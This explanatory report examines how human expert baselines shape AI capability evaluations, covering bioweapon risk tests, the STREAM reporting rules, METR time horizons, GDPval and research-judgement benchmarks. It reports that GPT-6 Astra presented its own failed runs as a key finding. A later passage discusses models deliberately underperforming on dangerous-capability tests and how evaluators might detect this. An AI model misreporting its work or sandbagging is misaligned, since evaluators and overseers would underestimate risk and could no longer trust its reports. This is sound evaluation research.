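To conclude from a test score that a model has reached one of these levels, the developer has to argue that a model that matches specialists on the test could supply what an attacker lacks. A written test supports this only in part, since a novice with excellent written advice may still ruin the experiment. It is safer to argue from a low score, because a model that does much worse than ordinary specialists on questions about a necessary skill probably can't replace them. Developers therefore rely on expert baselines mainly to rule out a danger.

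The right experts also depend on whether the test concerns new or known weapons. For new weapons, Anthropic's point of comparison is a few hundred of the world's best specialists, so recent graduates would be too weak a baseline. For known weapons, a model could be dangerous long before it matched those specialists, because a novice may need only the advice a competent technician would give. The most direct test of whether a model helps novices is an uplift study, which compares novices who have the model with similar novices who don't.

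### When a weak baseline overstates risk

Suppose ordinary specialists would average 60% on a laboratory test if they had suitable questions, enough time and a reason to try. A developer plans to add safeguards to any model that matches the average score of the specialists it tests. If those specialists are poorly chosen or bored and average only 45%, a model that scores 50% triggers the safeguards unnecessarily. If the developer recruits an elite team that averages 75%, a model can score 70%, well above ordinary specialists, without triggering them.

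The 45% baseline is too low, which makes a safety test overcautious. In a product announcement, the same baseline would let the company claim that its 50% model beats experts, which would make the model look better than it is.

| Mistake | Effect on the risk estimate | Effect on a product claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or unmotivated experts | Too high | Flatters the model |
| Experts stronger than the purpose requires | Too low | Makes the model look worse |
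| Model tested with poor instructions or tools | Too low | Makes the model look worse |
| Model tested only with its safeguards on | Too low if someone could get round them | Little effect on ordinary tasks |

A company that wants to release and sell a model benefits from a strong human baseline in safety tests and a weak one in advertisements. Readers can check whether it used the same experts for both.

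The baseline also affects the results of uplift studies. Suppose novices with the model complete 54% of a task and novices without it complete 20%, so the model appears to multiply their success by 2.7. If the novices without the model gave up early because they knew they had the worse tools, and would otherwise have completed 30%, the true figure is 1.8. A developer whose warning threshold is a twofold increase would add safeguards at 2.7 but not at 1.8.

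Sampling error also has different consequences for safety tests and product claims. Suppose ten specialists average 60%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 51% to 69%. If a model scores 55%, its developer cannot claim that it beats specialists, but also cannot safely say that it falls short of them. A cautious developer would set the warning line at the bottom of the interval, about 51%, while an honest advertiser would want the model to score above 69%.

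The case for caution depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* the harm to be expected if the developer releases such a model without extra safeguards, and *S* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth having when

*pH* > *S*.

If the harm would be 200 times the cost of a precaution, the precaution is justified at any chance of harm above 0.5%, so "we cannot rule it out" can be a sufficient reason to act. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records that the company released the model under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, describes how OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology.

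A false alarm still does harm. Filters meant to stop attackers can also block vaccine researchers, and staff who have seen several false alarms may dismiss a real one. A weak baseline also gives the developer an excuse to dismiss an inconvenient result just before a launch, since the experts really were poor. It is better to recruit suitable experts and add an explicit safety margin than to rely on a bad baseline to provide one by accident.

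### The baseline rules in STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark so that outsiders can judge the result. Staff of the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio helped write it, in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It criticises some reports for describing a model as "above human average" without defining the people it was compared with, and others for giving no human comparison where one is plainly relevant.

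The rules on baselines first require the developer to report how many people took part, what qualified them and how it found them. A description such as "twelve biologists with doctorates" leaves out their specialties and how they were recruited. Both matter, because a plant biologist may know little about viruses, and a developer's own employees may have seen similar questions before.

The human scores and their uncertainty come next. An average alone doesn't show whether one exceptional participant raised it, or whether the model beat the best person as well as the typical one. A full entry might read: "Twelve virologists answered 40 questions each and averaged 58% (95% interval, 50% to 66%); the best scored 74%." Readers can then move the warning threshold to whichever figure suits the threat.

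The developer must also describe differences between the human test and the AI test. OpenAI, for example, made the questions in ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. Scores usually fall without answer choices, as they did for the medical models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. If a developer gave the model open-ended questions but kept the human score from the multiple-choice version, the baseline would be too high and the model would look safer than it is.

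OpenAI avoided that mistake by recruiting 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience to answer the open-ended version, according to its 2025 system card for o3. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 54%. A model that scored 48% would pass a warning threshold set at the median but not one set at the consensus score. The median is closer to what an attacker would gain from hiring one specialist, while the consensus is closer to what a team could do.

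The developer should also report on elicitation, the effort made to draw out people's best performance, including how long participants had, what they could consult and what they were paid for doing well. It should now report access to AI separately, because participants who work at home and secretly ask a chatbot will raise the human baseline, perhaps close to the model's score, and make the model look less dangerous.

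Sometimes no human baseline is possible, for example when only a few hundred people in the world have the skill and most of them can't discuss it. The developer should then explain why a baseline is not appropriate or feasible, provide another point of comparison, and give the reasons for choosing it.

The easiest alternative to an expert baseline is the developer's previous model, but this comparison can hide how capable the new model is. Suppose specialists would average 60% on a test they have never taken, and five successive models score 40%, 47%, 54%, 61% and 68%. Each report after the first could truthfully describe a seven-point gain. The fourth model overtakes the specialists, but its report would not show that. Specialists could at least provide a fixed comparison by estimating what a competent colleague would score before anyone sees the model's result.

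The baselines in the companies' rules protect against the same problem. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and Google against a world without generative AI, so both count the combined gains from several generations of models. However, when Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. This is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker would probably choose the less protected model. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

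STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could meet every rule by accurately describing a weak baseline, such as six unmotivated students, though readers would then at least know to ignore the result. Where a detail could help an attacker, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead. Baselines should seldom need this exception, since knowing the number of experts and their hourly pay wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

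### Baselines in tests of Claude, GPT and Gemini

The best-known expert baseline in this field comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. The test has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

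The baseline is fairly strong under the STREAM rules. The participants had relevant qualifications, could look things up, and each answered questions that suited their background, whereas the model had to cover every specialty. Those choices favoured the people, which makes the model's lead more convincing.

Strict scoring helps explain why both the model and the experts scored low, and why 22% need not mean the experts were incompetent. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if the participant accepts every correct statement and rejects every incorrect one. If there are five statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly gets the whole question right 0.74⁵ = 22% of the time, and someone who judges 85% correctly does so 44% of the time. A model can therefore double the experts' score while being only 11 percentage points more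 accurate on each statement, and "twice as good as virologists" would greatly exaggerate that lead.

In an older post, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below "world-class experts" on this test to scoring comfortably above them. Götting's group describes its participants only as expert virologists. The difference matters under Anthropic's policy because beating typical virologists is strong evidence that a model can advise a novice, but much weaker evidence that it can replace one of the few hundred best specialists. Anthropic also wrote that Claude could not yet do science autonomously at an expert level, so it did not treat the score as a measure of the whole job.

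SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The filter for biological content was turned off, which was the right condition for estimating what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. On tests with fixed questions, the model exceeded "all expert human scores". It also performed strongly on multi-step tasks, but SecureBio found those results less conclusive.

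That phrase could mean that GPT-5.5 beat the experts' average on every test, or that it beat every individual expert. The second is a much stronger result, because on a 100-question test where 30 equally skilled people average 60%, luck alone will typically put the best of them at about 70%. Under the STREAM rules, the claim should appear with the expert average, the best score and the number of participants. Either way, the fixed-question tests can no longer help OpenAI rule out expert-level knowledge.

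To assess whether AI is accelerating AI research, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the pace of research itself as the comparator, not a panel of experts taking a test. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people stayed involved. Google argues in its framework that attackers might work harder than Google to get dangerous biological help out of a model, so those tests need a margin for error, but that no outsider is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. Its own progress is therefore good evidence of what the model can do in that field.

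This meets the demand for an explained alternative to a human baseline, but outsiders can't easily check it because they would need to know how fast Google's research would have gone without the model, which Google's staff have to estimate. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the rules, Frontier Risk approves of several recent changes but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

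### After models pass the experts

An expert baseline is useful as a warning threshold only while some models score below it. Once every new model beats the experts on a written test, the test can't distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and the developer needs other evidence.

Anthropic met this difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold in force at the time, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it had already promised for new models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This shifted part of the argument from the model's capabilities to how it would behave and whether anyone would notice.

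Experts then judge what the model's work means instead of setting a score for it to beat. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that internal tests over a few days, "in addition to expert assessments", led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Expert judgements can take in things that a score misses, such as whether a task resembles a real attack, but they have no confidence interval and readers can't recalculate them.

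Under the STREAM rules that apply at this stage, the developer should state in advance what result would show its conclusion to be wrong, report any notable disagreement about the interpretation, and say how much time its staff had to study the results before release. For example, if two of the five specialists who reviewed a model thought it dangerous, reporting only that "experts assessed the risk" would leave out the most important finding.

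More realistic tests are another option, but they also depend on assumptions. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its judgements about thresholds rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would develop a biological weapon, and that these judgements can't definitively predict misuse. An expert baseline can help show how difficult the required knowledge is, but not whether a lack of knowledge is what stops most attackers.

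A model may also do badly on purpose. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon treats awareness of being tested and deliberate underperformance as separate questions in its chemical and biological assessment. If a model recognised a dangerous-capability test and held back, a score below the experts' would lead evaluators to underestimate the risk. Unmotivated human participants make the baseline too low, but they may respond to a bonus for correct answers. To detect a model that is holding back, evaluators have to look for inconsistencies, such as failing easy questions about viruses while answering harder ones on harmless subjects.

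Poor elicitation can have the same effect even when the model does not intend it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, but it thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model. If a model scores five points below the experts without these techniques, the developer should try them before treating the gap as evidence of safety.

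### Official requirements and outside evaluators

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to AI companies' own safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests and comparison groups.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers method in more detail. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template based on the code and on SB 53. Its approach to testing includes state-of-the-art elicitation, internal and external validity, reproducibility and safety margins. Nobody could reproduce a human baseline without knowing who took part, and the baseline would have little external validity if the participants lacked the skill that an attacker needs. But STREAM offers developers more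 practical help with how many experts to recruit and how to pay them.

Government institutes in the US and the UK also take part in testing. OpenAI describes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as close partners in its work on biology. These institutes are well placed to hold details that a developer shouldn't publish, and they may be able to consult specialists a company can't recruit.

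Anthropic has also given outsiders a larger role in checking its conclusions. Under its current policy, it aims to have independent experts review its risk reports, which it publishes with some redactions. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to pick only friendly ones.

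The value of such access for expert baselines depends on whether it includes the raw records. An evaluator who could read them might find that the company dropped its three best participants, changed the warning line after seeing the model's score, or tested the experts for an hour and the model for a week. A published average would show none of this. A finding that the baseline was too high is also much less useful after the model's release, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't withdraw them.

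## Expert baselines in tests of professional and research work

A lot of professional work takes days and has no single right answer, unlike a set of 40 test questions that a virologist can answer in an afternoon. Testers have measured models on these longer tasks by how long they take people, whether judges prefer the model's output to a professional's, whether the output meets an employer's own requirements, and how it compares with the best result that hired experts could produce.

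### How long people take

METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can finish, measured as the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person eight hours in 20 minutes.

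METR first pays people to attempt the tasks. They know the field, such as software engineering or cybersecurity, but have not worked on the particular program before. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (for two attempts, the square root of one time multiplied by the other). METR drops the failed attempts and estimates the length of tasks for which it has no usable human time. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

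chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, which for this model are eight hours and two hours. An employer who needed the work to be right 99% of the time could trust it only with tasks of about five minutes.

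Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and two others give up after 10. METR would record the task as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed at least 10 hours each, the geometric mean of all four times is at least 7.7 hours, so a model that can do the task gets too little credit.

The choice of people has the opposite effect. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in one set of programs. At that ratio, an eight-hour time horizon could equal roughly 30 to 90 minutes of a maintainer's time. The contractor's time is the right comparison for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, and the maintainer's time is right for one that would use its own staff.

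The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has about 230 tasks. METR wanted longer tasks because most of the original ones took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks were long enough to make the model fail. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks.

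Kwa's group found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace has continued, the best models of December 2026 have horizons several times the test's 16-hour limit, and the test can establish little more than that they exceed it.

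The trend is less sensitive to the human baseline than any single horizon is. If every contractor took twice as long as necessary, all horizons would be double what they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if contractors did worse on long tasks than on short ones, which is quite likely, since a bored or badly paid contractor has more reason to give up on a task that takes all day.

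Another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much the human baseline can matter. Because people fail long tasks too, it measures a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one, rather than where the model succeeds 50% of the time. The figure in the title is about 840,000 years, an absurd result that the method can produce when the two curves fall at almost the same rate and barely cross. If people with better incentives would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this method drops to 35.9 minutes. The post's forecast of when models would reach human level moved much less, from early to late 2026.

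### Whose work judges prefer

Working time measures how long a task is but not how good the finished work is. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, compares finished work directly. Professionals from 44 occupations, averaging 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and each task came with a professional's finished version. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared that version with a model's, without being told which was which, and rated the model's as better, as good or worse.

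OpenAI's headline figure counts wins and ties together. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. If there are ties, a model that equals a professional will score above 50% on this measure, although readers tend to take 50% as the point of equality. Suppose two equally good professionals compete, and judges call 20% of the comparisons a tie. Each wins 40%, so each wins or ties 60%. With the same share of ties, a model that scored 55% would be slightly worse than its opponent. If each tie counted as half a win, 50% would mean equality.

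Judges also disagree. The economics podcast Justified Posteriors reports that two people judging the same pair of GDPval products agreed only 70% of the time. Suppose one product in each pair really is better, there are no ties, and each judge independently picks it with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.70,

which gives *q* = 82%. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win 18%. Disagreement of this kind pulls every result towards 50% and makes a large gap in quality look smaller. But some of it may be a real difference in taste, in which case there is no correct winner and the score predicts only how often a client chosen at random would prefer the model's work.

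A win rate also counts every loss the same. The podcast Justified Posteriors reports that 2.7% of the model's losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. For a model that loses half its comparisons, that is about one task in 74. The podcast presumes, probably correctly, that people make such errors much less often, but a fair comparison would have the judges check the professionals' losing work for them too.

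The Remote Labor Index uses a similar comparison, but AI agents score much lower on it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The share of projects on which the best AI agent did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. This is probably lower than GDPval's 83% mainly because many of the projects need 3D models, video or several files that work together.

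Even a good freelancer would not score 100% on this index. If a second professional of equal skill did every project, judges would prefer the first one's work about half the time, apart from ties. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, which made the index, could make it easier to interpret by having second professionals complete some of the projects and publishing their score next to the models' scores.

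Testers also have to decide whose work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their test leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. This is sensible for comparing the strongest models, but a government worried about clerical jobs would learn more from GDPval.

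### An employer's own standard

An employer can ask the simpler question of whether it would accept the work from its staff. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work twice. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research. Each model got roughly the context a new hire would get, a workspace with its own Google account, and one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

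Epoch graded the AI models' work by hand against a rubric listing each task's requirements. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two leading models averaged 65%. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which someone who read only its report could easily have believed.

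The second round, in November, also tested six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so whether they match the human baseline on that task depends on whether Epoch would otherwise use an employee or a contractor.

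Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would judge its employees on the rubric items, but their October summary gives no score for staff, so the 100% is a requirement rather than a human baseline. The summary shows a clean chart by an Epoch designer beside a cluttered one by Fable 5.1, which illustrates the standard but doesn't measure how often staff meet it.

Staff might not always meet that standard either. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a good employee meets each one 97% of the time, independently. The employee's first draft would meet all 20 only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). In an office, a colleague would point out the missing item and the employee would fix it, but the models had one attempt. Epoch could check this by mixing first drafts from its staff with the models' work and grading them all without names. Staff would probably still do much better on the research tasks, where the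 models' faults were more serious than a missed item.

The choice of tasks also affected the October result. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test useful for comparing new models. But if Epoch keeps removing them, "no model met our standard on any task" could remain true while AI takes over more of the work.

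### The best of several researchers

A more demanding test compares models with the best result among several experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this baseline to test how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and making models resist hostile instructions.

Coding skill would normally affect such a test, so Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the coding for every participant. The person or model under test describes an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports the results, without being told whether a person or a model asked for it. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 (a chip widely used to train AI) or 120 hours in total. A program scores the final product on data that the person or model never sees.

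The 24 human researchers had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, with an average of three. The best attempt at each task became its baseline.

Choosing the best attempt also selects for luck. Suppose equally good experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The better of two scores will average about 56 points, and the best of three about 58. A model that averages 54 would therefore score above the expert average but below the average for the better of two.

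Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and averaged the results, so the models got no such advantage. If a model with the same spread could keep the best of six runs, its score would rise from 54 to about 67. The one-sided selection favours people, so it makes a model's win more convincing and a narrow loss less convincing.

The main score, the compute multiplier, compares the computing time that the experts and the model needed to reach the same result. If the best expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The second score compares only the final results, on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1.

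| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24 to 1.11) | 0.84 (0.55 to 1.13) |

Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts on both scores, but "2.3 times as good as an expert" would be a poor summary because its final results were only 14% better. The leading models' compute multiplier has also grown faster than their final results. It has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their final results have doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up.

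The intervals in the table are too narrow because they account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the models' runs but treat the experts' results as fixed. Each task had two or three experts, and their results varied widely, so a different group could have produced a noticeably higher or lower baseline.

Working through an AI programmer may also have been harder for people. Software that checked the instructions rejected 5.6 of the experts' proposed experiments per run, mostly for leaving out details, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. But rejections used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system. Comparing the two run for run also gave the experts the benefit of higher spending. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the same money would have paid for 32 runs by the model.

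The tasks probably favoured the models, because anyone attempting them could check their progress with a quick and reliable score, which real research rarely offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts never attempted this version, so the 0.54 compares a model working without the score to people who had it. It can't show whether models or experts would cope better with messier work.

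Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions contained one either. Without that comparison, the result could have suggested that models lack an originality that experts have. Most of the experts' submissions were new combinations of known methods, as were most of the better submissions by models.

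### When experts agree only in part

*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic, uses experts' opinions as the answer key, whereas TasteVal uses the results of experiments. Models chose one AI safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Guessing between two options scores 50% on average. The best model scored 10 points above that and humans scored 27 points above it, so the model covered a little over a third of the distance from chance to human performance. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%. The model may hardly have been better than guessing, particularly since it was the top scorer among several and its score may partly reflect luck.

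The 77% doesn't mean that experts choose the worse proposal 23% of the time, because the label can be the mistake. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, one expert writes each label, and all experts are equally good and make independent errors. As with the GDPval judges, two experts match when both are right or both are wrong. A match rate of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time. The same reasoning gives these results for anyone who takes the test:

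| How often the test-taker picks the better proposal | Expected match with the labels |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 64% | 60% |
| 87% (a typical expert) | 77% |
| 100% | 87% |

Because the answer key contains errors, even a perfect judge would score only 87%. We can't tell from a score of 80% whether a model judges better than the experts or has learned their habits, such as a preference for confident writing, and so matches their mistakes. If the experts share many of their errors, each is right less than 87% of the time, and the problem is worse.

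The calculation also assumes that one proposal in each pair is better. Two good researchers may prefer different projects because they disagree about which dangers matter, in which case a model's low agreement with the labels reflects a difference of opinion rather than an error. Testers can reduce this problem by collecting several independent labels for each pair and reporting results separately for the pairs all the experts agreed on. Poor performance on those pairs is much more likely to reflect error.

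Newer models have not clearly improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports a November rerun in which two other new models scored near 50%. On 92 pairs, a score a few points below 50% can easily be due to chance. A much lower score would mean that the model consistently prefers proposals that experts reject, which could reflect poor judgement or different priorities. TASTE cannot show which, because, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, it scores models against experts' preferences rather than research outcomes. Funding some of the rejected proposals would help to settle the question, but the results could take years.

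### Beyond the available experts

Once a model beats every expert a tester can hire, there is no human score to compare with its further gains. The easiest response is to make the task harder until people lead again. Epoch did this with the strategy game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty, which left almost no room for improvement. At the hardest difficulty it won 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%.

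Testers can't directly adjust the difficulty of professional work, so they usually make tasks harder by making them longer, which makes expert baselines expensive. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn count for their experts, three expert attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work (160 hours) would cost about $57,000. Fifty such tasks would cost nearly $3 million, and some of the attempts would fail. The models the test was meant for might also be out of date by the time the experts finished.

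Another possibility is to compare a new model with experts indirectly, through an older model. If the new model needs half the computing time of the older one, and the older one needed half the time of the experts, the new model's multiplier is 4. Jaffe and Sherburn already score the newest models this way, comparing Opus 5.5 with the best runs of Opus 5.0 and then converting the result into human terms. This method can extend the scale after models are no longer compared directly with people, but each conversion adds uncertainty, and the ratio between two steps varied up to ninefold from task to task. After several steps, a score of "20 times an expert" would be very weak evidence of how a model compares with people.

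Some results need no human baseline because anyone can check them. A computer can check a fully formal proof even if no mathematician could have found it, and a tester can see whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate without knowing how to invent one. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski discuss Epoch's set of unsolved mathematical problems. The failure of earlier mathematicians to solve such a problem is a rough human baseline, though a weak one if only a few people tried.

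Relying on experts' impressions is riskier for work at this level. Experts may think a legal brief or research plan is wrong when it is better than any of theirs, or be persuaded by a bad one. Using an AI judge does not yet solve this, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Testers can check AI judges by planting mistakes in the work and seeing whether the judges catch them, as a hospital can with its auditors.

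For many decisions, the next human baseline should be experts who use AI. The researchers in TasteVal worked without it, which is right for comparing a model's judgement with a person's. But a laboratory deciding whether to let Opus 5.5 run experiments alone needs to know whether its researchers would get further with Opus 5.5 than the model would by itself. If they would, their combined result is a higher standard than any in these tests, and it rises whenever the model improves.
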